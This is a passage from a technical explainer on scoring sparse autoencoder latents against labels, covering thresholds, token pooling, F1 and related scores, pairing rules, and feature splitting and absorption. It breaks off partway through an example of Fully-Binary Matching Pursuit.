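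Missing labels turn correct firings into false positives. They don't affect recall if the gaps are random, because recall considers only the recorded domains. Simon and Zou examined some of these apparent errors. One latent fired on a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Swiss-Prot label, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for the exception. A second latent pointed to missing labels for the Peptidase S1 domain, and other databases confirmed the omissions. A third suggested binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars, but Simon and Zou say these sites need further validation.

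These corrections are useful but may not be discoveries. According to a review of the preprint on the site PREreview, BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, would probably have suggested the same annotations. Checking only the false positives also biases the scores in the latent's favor. Each missing label found this way raises the latent's precision, but unlabeled domains where the latent didn't activate are never found, so they can't lower its recall. A fair correction would also check a sample of the cases where the latent didn't activate.

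Coarse labels lower recall, as happened with the latent for Armenia and Turkey in the newsgroup about the Middle East. Domain-adjusted recall helps only when the label covers too much of each domain. If a label combines ten kinds of domain and a latent detects one of them, its adjusted recall is still 0.10.

Nested labels have the opposite effect and can inflate the number of matches. The latent in the last two rows of the table matches both the subtype and the whole kind at an F1 above 0.5. If a latent detects the subtype perfectly, this happens whenever the subtype makes up more than a third of the kind. InterPLM's label list includes catch-all entries that overlap with specific ones, so its headline count of 2,548 may include double counting. The methods section describes a count of latent–label pairs, but a figure caption describes a count of latents. If 2,548 is a count of latents, it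 is 25% of the dictionary, yet Simon and Zou also write that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of latents across layers. Counting pairs would explain the difference, but so would averaging over layers.

One remedy is to measure how much the narrower label adds to the broader one. Jedryszek and Crook found a latent that fired on the amino acid histidine, often within a three-part motif (histidine, arginine, aspartate) typical of enzymes called kinases. Histidines from this motif were 4,516 times as common among its firings as among all amino acids. Much of that figure arises simply because the latent fires on histidine. Compared with other histidines, the ratio was 114, which is still strong evidence for the motif. For a latent that supposedly detected glycine in loops, the ratio fell from 1.85 to 1.13, so "glycine" alone describes it nearly as well.

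### Whether labels are the right standard

Färber and colleagues object to grading unsupervised methods by class labels. They write about clustering, which sorts items into groups, but their argument applies equally to latents. Data usually have several valid groupings, and a label set records only one of them, so a method that finds another will get a low score for a correct result.

They illustrate this with Pendigits, a collection of handwritten digits stored as successive pen positions. It has ten classes, one per digit, but they found almost thirty meaningful groups. Some people start a 9 in the upper right corner and others start lower down, while many 3s and 9s end in the same curve. They also ran a standard clustering method on the colors alone in a collection of 110,250 photographs of 1,000 objects. It put the front views of three similar boxes of baking mix in one group and the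 side and back views in another. Scored against the label for the exact object, both groups look like failures, even though the photographs in each have an obvious similarity.

Färber and colleagues conclude that a clustering method's quality can't be judged by its agreement with traditional class labels, and add that rediscovering known classes isn't the purpose of unsupervised learning. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) also rejects class labels as ground truth, based on three case studies. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) still uses them that way. It adopts what it calls the standard setting, in which the classes capture all meaningful structure and any finer division is unnecessary complexity. Under that assumption, separating the two ways of writing a 9 would count as a fault.

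*An Information-Theoretic External Cluster-Validity Measure* (2013) takes the milder view that the score is always relative to one classification but is still worth having, because measures that use outside labels tend to be the most reliable available. Peel and colleagues argue that if groups found in a network correlate with metadata, it is reasonable to conclude that the metadata have something to do with how the network formed. If they don't correlate, the metadata may be irrelevant, the groups may reflect another aspect of the network, the network may have no groups to find, or the algorithm may have performed badly.

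Their main example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers commonly test whether algorithms can recover the factions from the members' friendships and other contacts. One standard statistical model fits best when it divides the club into leaders and followers, and the factions are a second good solution. A variant that allows some members to have many more contacts than others comes closer to the factions, so it looks like the better model. Peel and colleagues point out that the ranking might have been reversed if the surviving records had listed the club's officers instead, even with the same network.

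Färber and colleagues' objection is stronger when researchers use the total number of matched labels to rank methods. In InterPLM, SAE latents matched 143 labels and neurons matched 15, which shows that the latents line up with Swiss-Prot better than the neurons do. These totals don't measure how much biology either set contains, and another list of labels could give a different ratio.

### Precautions before scoring

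The label list should be final before anyone looks at what the latents fire on. Otherwise researchers can find a perfect label for almost any latent. For example, "comic books for sale" fits one of the newsgroup latents better than any label on the original list. Before computing the results, Jedryszek and Crook decided by hand which amino acids and which annotation category each description implied. Färber and colleagues want researchers to add newly discovered groups to the benchmarks. That is compatible with this rule as long as they test each new label on items that weren't used to come up with it.

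Text that gives away the label has to stay out of the input, as the email signatures showed. Information about the label can also leak in through whoever proposes the labels. When Claude described the Boltz-1 latents, it saw nearby Swiss-Prot annotations, including a note marking the active site next to the histidine in the kinase motif. Jedryszek and Crook therefore scored the descriptions again without the proteins that Claude had seen, and no verdict changed. When they also removed every other protein that had supplied an example for the latent being tested, two latents, including the kinase one, had too few firings left to test, and a third no longer passed.

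Finally, some data should play no part in choosing thresholds or pairs. Simon and Zou made these choices on one half of their proteins and checked the matches on the other. But their methods section doesn't describe keeping closely related proteins in the same half, so some of the test proteins may have been near copies of ones already used. Data from a different source are a harder test. The paper on Evo 2, a language model for DNA, had reported an SAE latent that detects prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. When *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this latent on its own genomes, the latent fired cleanly on the prophages in some and produced noise or stray firings in others.

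## Turning firing into yes or no and choosing a score

An SAE latent gives a number for every token, but precision, recall and F1 require a yes or no for every item. Converting the numbers requires a threshold and, when the labels apply to whole texts, a rule for combining tokens. The same latent can look excellent or useless depending on the threshold, the combining rule and the choice of score.

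### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule counts any activation above zero as firing. It needs no tuning, and the cut-off isn't arbitrary, because a latent at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction. But its meaning depends on the SAE's design. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents with the tags that users put on forum posts. The SAEs they used learn a separate cut-off for each latent during training and set everything below it to zero, so "above zero" already means "above a learned threshold". Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, worked with SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations for each image, so a latent can be zero on a picture of a dog just because $k$ other latents had larger activations.

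A threshold of zero also counts the faintest activation as a full yes. The Arabic latent from the first section was far more precise where it was strongly active, so a stricter cut-off can pay off. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, set theirs as a fraction $t$ of the largest activation the latent reaches anywhere in the data:

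$$\text{latent } i \text{ fires on } \mathbf{x} \quad \text{if} \quad f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}$$

They trained SAEs on small language models that predict moves in chess and Othello, with labels such as "there is a knight on f3", and tried ten values of $t$ from 0 to 0.9. The best value was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. A relative threshold makes latents with different scales comparable, but it depends on a single value, the latent's maximum activation. Suppose a latent is active on all 50 hockey posts and on nothing else, with an activation of 1 on 49 of them and 50 on the last. At $t = 0.1$ the threshold is 5, so the latent counts as firing on only one post, and recall drops from 1 to 0.02.

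*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses one absolute threshold for a whole SAE, the median of all positive activations pooled over latents and examples. This discards the weaker half of all firings, but the share discarded varies by latent, and a latent whose activations are all small may never count as firing.

Another option is to treat the latent as firing on a fixed top percentage of items, say the 5% with the highest activations, as Oikarinen and colleagues do for neurons. This fixes the firing rate in advance, which limits the best possible score. If a label covers 1% of the items and the latent fires on 5%, precision can't exceed 0.2. The rule also suits ordinary neurons better than SAE latents. A latent that is active on only 0.1% of items has no well-defined top 5%, because nearly all the items in that group would be tied at zero.

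Researchers can also tune the threshold, ideally on data that they don't use for the final score. Oikarinen and colleagues set aside a random 5% of the neurons, chose the percentile that worked best on them, and applied it to the other 95%. Jørgensen and Hansen instead try nineteen thresholds for every pair of latent and tag and keep the highest score, so they choose the threshold on the same posts they use for the final score. Trying nineteen thresholds hardly affects the score for a tag with thousands of posts, but it can inflate the score for a tag with only a handful. This is one reason to drop rare tags, and Jørgensen and Hansen drop those with fewer than 50 posts. The inflation grows when researchers also search over many latents.

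### What a threshold discards

Jacquier and colleagues' results show how much information the strength of an activation carries. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on image models and found the ImageNet class on which each latent fired most often. They computed each latent's precision for that class twice, first counting every activation above zero equally and then weighting each image by activation strength. For a standard SAE with $k = 32$ on the vision model ViT, mean precision was 0.24 unweighted and 0.42 weighted. With $k = 128$, it was 0.07 unweighted and 0.22 weighted.

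The unweighted numbers are low largely because an average latent fires on more images than a class contains. With $k = 32$, an average latent fires on 32/8,192 of the images, or 0.39%, while each of the 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1%. A latent with the average firing rate therefore can't have a precision above 0.26, even if it fires on every image in its class. With $k = 128$ the limit is 0.06. Raising the threshold or weighting by activation strength makes images with strong activations count for more.

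*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to ignore how strongly an SAE latent fires. In the paper's data, a typical latent fires on fewer than 0.01% of text excerpts. The paper argues that a predictor with only two outputs, zero when the latent doesn't fire and its average activation when it does, would capture most of the variation. Predicting whether a latent fires therefore matters more than predicting its exact strength.

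Yet their own experiments show that weak and strong firings can differ in kind. They had a language model write descriptions of more than 500 latents and tested each description on 100 excerpts that activated the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. Descriptions based on only the strongest activations were concise and good at excluding excerpts that didn't activate the latent, but they fit the weaker activations poorly. Descriptions based on the full range were sometimes too vague to be meaningful. A threshold of zero includes both kinds of firing in one score, and a high threshold leaves out the weak ones. Reporting precision at several thresholds, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic, avoids having to choose a single threshold.

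### From tokens to whole texts

When a label applies to a whole text, the latent's activations on individual tokens must be combined into one value. The usual method, max-pooling, takes the largest activation, so the latent counts as firing on a text if it fires on any token. This suits latents that respond to a single word, such as "goalie". *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the maximum with the average in classifiers that detect false statements by language models. The maximum did better in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, probably because averaging dilutes a strong signal at a few tokens. Those classifiers combine many features, so the result may not apply to single latents.

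The weakness of max-pooling is the length effect from the previous section. If the chance of a stray firing is $q$ per token and the accidents are independent, a text of $n$ tokens fires with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If the latent wrongly fires on each token with independent probability $q = 0.001$, it wrongly fires at least once in 6% of unlabeled 64-token texts and 63% of unlabeled 1,000-token texts. Suppose 5% of texts carry the label and the latent correctly fires on all of them. Its precision is 0.46 and its F1 is 0.63 on the short texts, compared with 0.08 and 0.14 on the long ones, even though it responds to each token in the same way.

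In practice, stray firings aren't independent. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) points out that neighboring moments in a recording are correlated, so a false alarm usually lasts for several of them. If stray firings come in runs of five tokens at the same overall rate, the shares of texts that are false positives fall to about 1% of short texts and 18% of long ones, which still leaves far more among the long texts.

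Jørgensen and Hansen avoid the problem by using the share of tokens on which the latent fires. They count the latent as firing on a post if that share exceeds a threshold, which they vary from 5% to 95%. Length no longer raises the expected value, but the rule excludes some good detectors. A latent that fires only on "goalie", once in a 200-token post, has a share of 0.5%, below even the lowest threshold. The rule therefore favors latents that stay active throughout a discussion.

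Results also depend on how activations are combined across tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps the largest activations at each token and adds them up over the text, so longer texts tend to get larger totals. Tests on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used latents as inputs to a classifier. Taking the maximum activation worked best on synthetic text, but using only the last token's activation worked better on a dataset labeled "human".

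*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages the model's activation vectors over a whole passage before passing them to the SAE. On documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of its training examples, this SAE identified the main subjects more reliably than summed token latents did. The evidence consists of example documents. The method also needs an SAE trained on averages, so it can't improve the score of an existing latent.

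### Scores beyond F1

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. The more general F-beta score lets the researcher decide how much recall matters:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is F1. Raising $\beta$ shifts weight from precision to recall. The hockey latent from the first section had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, so its $F_{0.5}$ is 0.71 and its $F_2$ is 0.63.

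*Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the number of items that both fire and carry the label by the number that do at least one of these. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

The hockey latent has an IoU of 30/60 = 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 rises whenever IoU does, so the two scores rank latents in the same order. However, a minimum score of 0.5 is stricter for IoU than for F1.

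*Accuracy* is the share of all items on which the latent's firing matches the label, and it is 0.97 for the hockey latent. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of labeled items on which the latent fires and the share of unlabeled items on which it does not, and it is 0.79 for the same latent.

The remaining scores can use the activations themselves, with no threshold. One is the AUC, introduced above with the hospital summaries, in which a tie between a labeled and an unlabeled item counts half. If the activations are only yes or no, it equals balanced accuracy. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) lowers the threshold step by step from the highest activation and averages the precision along the way, weighting each step by the recall it adds:

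$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\, P_j$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall at the $j$-th threshold. Random activations give an AUPRC close to the base rate.

*Correlation* (Pearson's) measures how closely the activation $a$ and the label $c$, written as 0 or 1, rise and fall together across $N$ items:

$$r = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{(a_n - \bar{a})(c_n - \bar{c})}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

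Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{c}$ are averages, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are standard deviations. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. It is 0.66 for the hockey latent when firing is written as 0 or 1.

### Common labels, rare labels and a latent that always fires

A latent that fires on every item has a recall of 1, and its precision is the base rate $p$. Its F1 is therefore

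$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

A latent that fires on every item has an F1 of 0.67 for a label on half of the items, 0.41 for the five "comp" newsgroups, and 0.02 for a label on 1% of the items. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore below this baseline in the first case and far above it in the last. No uninformative latent has a higher expected F1, because one that fires at random on a share $r$ of the items has an F1 of about $2pr/(p+r)$, where $p$ is the share of items with the label, and this rises until $r$ reaches 1.

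The base rate also changes the F1 of a latent that does carry information. The hockey latent fires on 60% of posts labeled hockey and about 1% of the others. With those rates fixed, the latent's F1 would be 0.75 if hockey posts made up half of the collection. It is 0.67 at their actual share of 5%, and would be 0.10 at 0.1%. Differences in F1 between labels therefore partly reflect how common the labels are.

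Jørgensen and Hansen correct for this with a calibrated F1, the value the latent would have if every label had the same base rate $\pi_0$. It reweights the false positives according to the true base rate $\pi$:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1 - \pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1 - \pi)}$$

They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which makes each false positive count 53 times for a label with a base rate of 5%. They chose this heavy penalty even though they expect many of their false positives to be correct firings with a missing tag. For example, someone who mentions Europe in a post about PhD applications may not tag it "Europe". They argue that the penalty raises the chosen threshold, so that a post counts only if the latent fires on much of it, and that such posts are more likely to carry the tag. A simulation supports the claim that the threshold rises. They chose 0.001 by adjusting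 $\pi_0$ until the resulting labels best described what happened when they forced the latents on, so it may not suit other data. The simulation also shows that the calibrated score varies widely when a label has only a few dozen examples.

Accuracy and AUC have a more serious problem with rare labels. Take 100,000 posts, of which 100 carry a label, and four latents whose activations are only yes or no:

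| Latent fires on | Accuracy | AUC | AUPRC | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0 | undefined |
| The 100 labeled posts and 1,000 others | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 50 of the labeled posts | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Exactly the 100 labeled posts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy ranks a latent that never fires above one that fires on every labeled post and on 1,000 unlabeled ones. AUC gives the second latent 0.995, even though ten out of eleven of its firings are wrong. The 99,900 unlabeled posts dominate both scores, and the 1,000 mistakes are only 1% of them. AUPRC, F1 and correlation show the problem clearly because the unlabeled posts on which the latent doesn't fire have little or no effect on these scores.

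### Removing and adding labels to test the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this kind of failure, asking which ones always rank the right label above one that is too narrow or too broad. They started with the neuron that fires on pets, described in the first section. IoU gives "dog" 0.67, "cat" 0.33, "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5, so the right label has the highest score, as it does with F1.

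The paper treats the neuron's activity as the truth, which swaps the names of precision and recall. It also calculates "AUC", "AUPRC" and "balanced accuracy" this way, and adds "inverse" to the names of the usual versions, as in "inverse AUC". IoU, accuracy, correlation and F1 are the same whether the neuron's activity or the label is treated as the truth.

The *missing-labels test* removes the correct label from a random half of the items that carry it, which makes the label too narrow. The *extra-labels test* doubles the number of labelled items by adding the label to random new ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a fall if it was more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They used eight sets of real units from image and language models, as well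 as simulated neurons that matched their label perfectly, with base rates from about 50% down to 0.01%.

The table has the results for the real units, with the label as the truth unless it says otherwise. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons with known functions, where 1 is perfect:

| Score | Falls when half the labels go | Falls when labels double | Known functions |
|---|---|---|---|
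| Precision (the paper's "recall") | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Recall (the paper's "precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| **F1** | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| **IoU** | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy, activity as truth | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| AUC, activity as truth | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
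| AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.69 |
| **AUPRC, activity as truth** | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| **Correlation** | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| **Cosine similarity** | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.80 |
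| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |

The five scores in bold passed. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. The mean activation difference compares average activation on labeled and unlabeled items, and weighted pointwise mutual information is higher for labels that are more likely on firing items than elsewhere. The usual AUPRC failed only for simulated neurons with a label on about half of the items, so it remains a reasonable choice for rare labels.

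The simulated neurons show why rare labels cause most of the failures. When a neuron matches its label perfectly, removing half of the labels leaves recall at 1 but cuts precision to 0.5, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Doubling the labels leaves precision at 1 and cuts recall to 0.5, which gives the same F1. Neither result depends on the label's base rate $p$. Accuracy falls by only $p/2$ when half of the labels are removed and by $p$ when they are doubled. For a label on 0.1% of the items, removing half of the labels therefore lowers accuracy by 0.0005.

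Precision never fell in the extra-labels test because extra labels can turn a false positive into a true positive, but never the reverse. Studies that check only the items with the highest activations measure only precision, so they share its bias toward labels that are too broad. They are popular because they save the work of labeling items on which the latent doesn't fire.

Adding a few random items doesn't fix this. In the top-and-random version, half of the sample came from the strongest 0.2% of activations and half came at random from the whole dataset, and correlation went from passing to failing. The balanced sets of Paulo and colleagues raise the same concern. Suppose a description fits 90% of the excerpts on which a latent fires and 10% of the others. In a set with 100 of each, the latent fires on 90% of the excerpts that fit, a recall of 0.90. If the latent fires on 0.01% of ordinary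 text, its recall there is 0.0009, because the description also fits 10% of the far more numerous excerpts on which the latent doesn't fire. Balanced sets are still useful for comparing descriptions of the same latent, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that a researcher can correct for uneven sampling by weighting the items.

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests using real categories from the WordNet dictionary, such as a broader class of animal, instead of random changes, and the same five scores passed. F1 has one weakness that doesn't show in the averages. For the final layer of a network trained to recognize places, removing half of the labels lowered F1 for only 57% of neurons, compared with 99% for correlation. This may be because removing labels barely changes F1 when a neuron fires on far fewer items than carry the label, so chance decides whether it rises or falls.

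Failing the missing-labels test can be an advantage. If annotators overlooked many items at random, a score that ignores missing labels will be closer to the truth, as recall was for the incomplete protein annotations. But you then need another way to check whether the label is too narrow.

### Which scores find a known function

A score can pass both tests and still be poor at picking the right label out of hundreds. To measure this, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function they knew, mostly from the final layers of classifiers, where training assigns each neuron to a class. They scored every combination of neuron and label, then used AUPRC to measure how well the scores ranked the correct pairs above the others. Averaged over ten setups, correlation did best with 0.88, and F1 reached 0.81.

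Precision averaged 0.67, but its results varied widely. It scored 0.999 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, then dropped to 0.08 when the researchers added 400 broader categories and a neuron for each, while F1 still scored 0.88. Precision dropped because a neuron that fires only on dogs has the same precision for "animal" as for "dog".

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation beats F1 because thresholding loses information and no single percentile suits every neuron. Tuning the threshold separately for each latent might close part of the gap. They also caution that final-layer neurons may differ from hidden ones. SAE latents differ further because they aren't trained to detect a class and their activations can be very uneven. A latent with an activation of 1 on 49 hockey posts, 50 on the fiftieth, and 0 on all other posts is a perfect detector at a threshold of zero, but its correlation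 with the label is only 0.27. For such latents, it makes sense to compute both scores and look at the activations when the scores disagree.

Cosine similarity is also flawed because it changes when a constant is added to every activation, even though this doesn't affect what the neurons detect. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of one set of neurons, cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while every other score stayed the same.

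### When precision is enough

Precision alone is the right score when the label is known to be broader than the latent's subject, as with the latent for Armenia and Turkey. Even a perfect detector of that subject would have an F1 of only 0.33 with the Middle East newsgroup as the label.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on precision for a similar reason. A chess latent may respond to a common arrangement of several pieces, which would give it high precision for each piece but low recall, since every piece also stands on its square in other positions. In 1,000 games they looked for latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for some piece on some square. In another 1,000 games they predicted that a piece was present whenever any of its latents fired. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the best chess SAEs scored 0.85 on this measure, called board reconstruction, while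 the average F1 of the best single latent for each label was 0.48.

The two figures measure different abilities. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) stresses that the first uses all the latents at once, while the second uses only the best latent for each label. The gap is still good evidence that many latents with low recall are accurate partial detectors that together cover much of the board. But not all of the 0.85 reflects knowledge of the position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that when pieces on their starting squares are counted, board reconstruction was already 0.52 in the model's first layer, where probes find little information about the board. Those pieces are easy to predict early in a game.

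Interpreting a high precision therefore requires the label's base rate and the number of times the latent fired. A latent that always fires would pass a precision threshold of 0.95 for any label that applies to more than 95% of the items. A latent with a true precision of 0.6 that fires just three times has a 22% chance of firing only on items with the label.

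## Pairing latents with labels

InterPLM had 10,240 latents and 433 labels, so scoring every latent-label pair gives about 4.4 million numbers. Researchers use a pairing rule to choose the few they report, and the choice of rule can make the same latents look like a success or a failure.

### Four pairing rules on one example

Suppose a collection has 100 posts about hockey and 100 about baseball, and all 200 also carry the broader label "sport". Latent 1 fires on all 200 posts. Latent 2 fires on 40 of the hockey posts, and latent 3 fires on 30 other hockey posts. None of them fires anywhere else. Their F1 scores are:

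| | hockey | baseball | sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Latent 2 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Latent 3 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.26 |

*The best latent for each label* is the one with the highest score in that label's column. Here it is latent 1 for all three labels, with a mean F1 of 0.78. This rule is useful for checking whether any latent detects a given property. The mean doesn't show that a single latent produced all three scores, or that no latent picks out baseball over hockey.

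*The best label for each latent* is the one with the highest score in that latent's row, which is "sport" for latent 1 and "hockey" for the other two. This rule suits someone who wants to name the latents, or to know how much of a dictionary the labels can describe. It gives every latent a label, however poor the fit, so it needs a minimum score. It also counts a label once for every latent that matches it, which is one reason InterPLM could have up to 2,548 matches in a layer but only 143 matched labels.

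*Strict one-to-one assignment* uses each latent and each label at most once and maximizes the total score. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best assignment without trying every combination. In the example, it pairs latent 1 with "sport", latent 2 with "hockey" and latent 3 with "baseball", for a mean F1 of 0.52. The baseball pair has an F1 of 0 and exists only because nothing else was left. The rule tests whether each label has its own detector, which is reasonable when a method should produce one latent per category. It is too strict for nested labels, which can legitimately share a latent. Klotz and colleagues use "one-to-one" more loosely, for a rule that picks the best latent for each label and can pick the same latent more than once.

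*A group of latents for each label* can score higher than any single latent. Latents 2 and 3 together fire on 70 hockey posts and no other posts, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82. A high group score means that a few latents jointly carry the information, even if no single latent matches the label well.

### Feature splitting

Latents 2 and 3 split the hockey posts between them, an example of *feature splitting*, which Bricken and colleagues first described in SAEs. A property with one latent in a small dictionary may have several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, separate latents for "algebra" and "geometry" may replace a single "mathematics" latent.

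Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting with an unambiguous label, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and the SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for it, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded its activations on the new word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and kept the other 20% for testing.

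They paired each letter with the latent whose encoder weights pointed most nearly the same way as the letter's probe. Usually one latent clearly stood out, or at most a couple did. Pairing by score instead, using the single latent that worked best as a classifier, gave similar results.

No SAE's latents matched the F1 of the probes. The kind of error depended on the SAE's *L0*, the average number of latents active on a token. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. Mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because results also varied from letter to letter.

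Some of the missing recall came from splitting. In one SAE for the model's earliest layer, two latents pointed toward the probe for L. One activated most strongly on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". The best-latent rule can count only one of them, so L gets a lower score than a letter with a single latent, even though the two latents together detect it well.

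To find such cases automatically, the researchers trained probes that could use only $k$ latents, with $k$ rising from 1 to 15. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised the F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose after seeing that clear splits raised it by 0.05 to 0.10. The F1 for L jumped when the probe could use two latents instead of one, while the F1 for N hardly changed. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

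Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because anyone can recognize both halves. For some purposes, separate latents for "l" and "L" may even be more useful than one.

### Feature absorption

The other source of missing recall is harder to notice. An SAE for layer 3 has a latent that looks like a good detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell that word and the probe classifies it correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. A general latent doesn't fire on some items it should cover, and a more specific latent carries the general information for those items.

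The researchers checked that the "short" latent carried the information about the letter S. The direction it adds to the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's similarity. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as the main latent's, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than setting any other latent to zero. After they removed the S component from its direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

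Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Let $\mathbf{d}_S$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}$ the direction for the word itself, both of length 1 and at right angles. If the activation vector for "short" is the sum of the two, an SAE can rebuild it with two latents or with one:

$$\mathbf{x} = 1 \cdot \mathbf{d}_S + 1 \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{short}} \qquad \text{(activations sum to 2)}$$

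$$\mathbf{x} = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{d}_S + \mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{(activation is } \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\text{)}$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty. The second requires the general latent to be inactive on "short", which the encoder can achieve with the weights $\mathbf{d}_S - \mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}$. The dot product of these weights with the activation vector is 1 for other words starting with S and 0 for "short". Training therefore favors a latent for "starts with S, except 'short'". A latent with this kind of exception can reduce the penalty whenever one property always implies another, as happens with nested labels.

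Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with four properties, each with its own direction. Property 0 was present 25% of the time and the others 5% of the time each. When the properties occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned each of them perfectly. They then let property 1 occur only together with property 0, still 5% of the time overall. After this change, latent 0 fired only when property 0 was present without property 1. Its recall for property 0 was therefore 20/25 = 0.80, with a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Latent 1 fired when both properties were present, and its direction combined the directions of both.

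To measure absorption in real SAEs, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but for which all the latents found by the splitting test were inactive. They then measured how much each active latent affected the model's spelling of the word. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and had a clearly larger effect than the next one. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words that met these criteria.

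The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on two other language models. They consider their measure an underestimate because it excludes words for which several latents share the absorption and words on which the main latent fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

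Both splitting and absorption lower the recall of the best single latent. Splitting divides the items by a recognizable distinction, such as uppercase versus lowercase. The items missed because of absorption look arbitrary, and someone who reads only the items with the highest activations will never see them. Grouping latents can recover the missed items in both cases, but after absorption the group may need a separate latent for each absorbed word.

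### Building a group with Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

The obvious way to form a group is to take the latents with the highest individual scores, but these often fire on the same items. Klotz and colleagues propose a procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, that looks for latents that complement each other:

1. Start with an empty group. The *residual* is the set of labeled items that the group has yet to cover, so at first it contains all of them.
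2. Score every latent against the residual, using $F_\beta$, and take the latent with the highest score.
3. Remove from the residual every item on which this latent fires.
4. Join the latent to the group by OR, so that the group fires on an item if at least one of its latents does.
5. Compute the group's F1 against the full label. If it has not improved, drop the new latent and stop. Otherwise return to step 2, until the group reaches a maximum size.

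Suppose a label covers items 1 to 6, and three latents are available:

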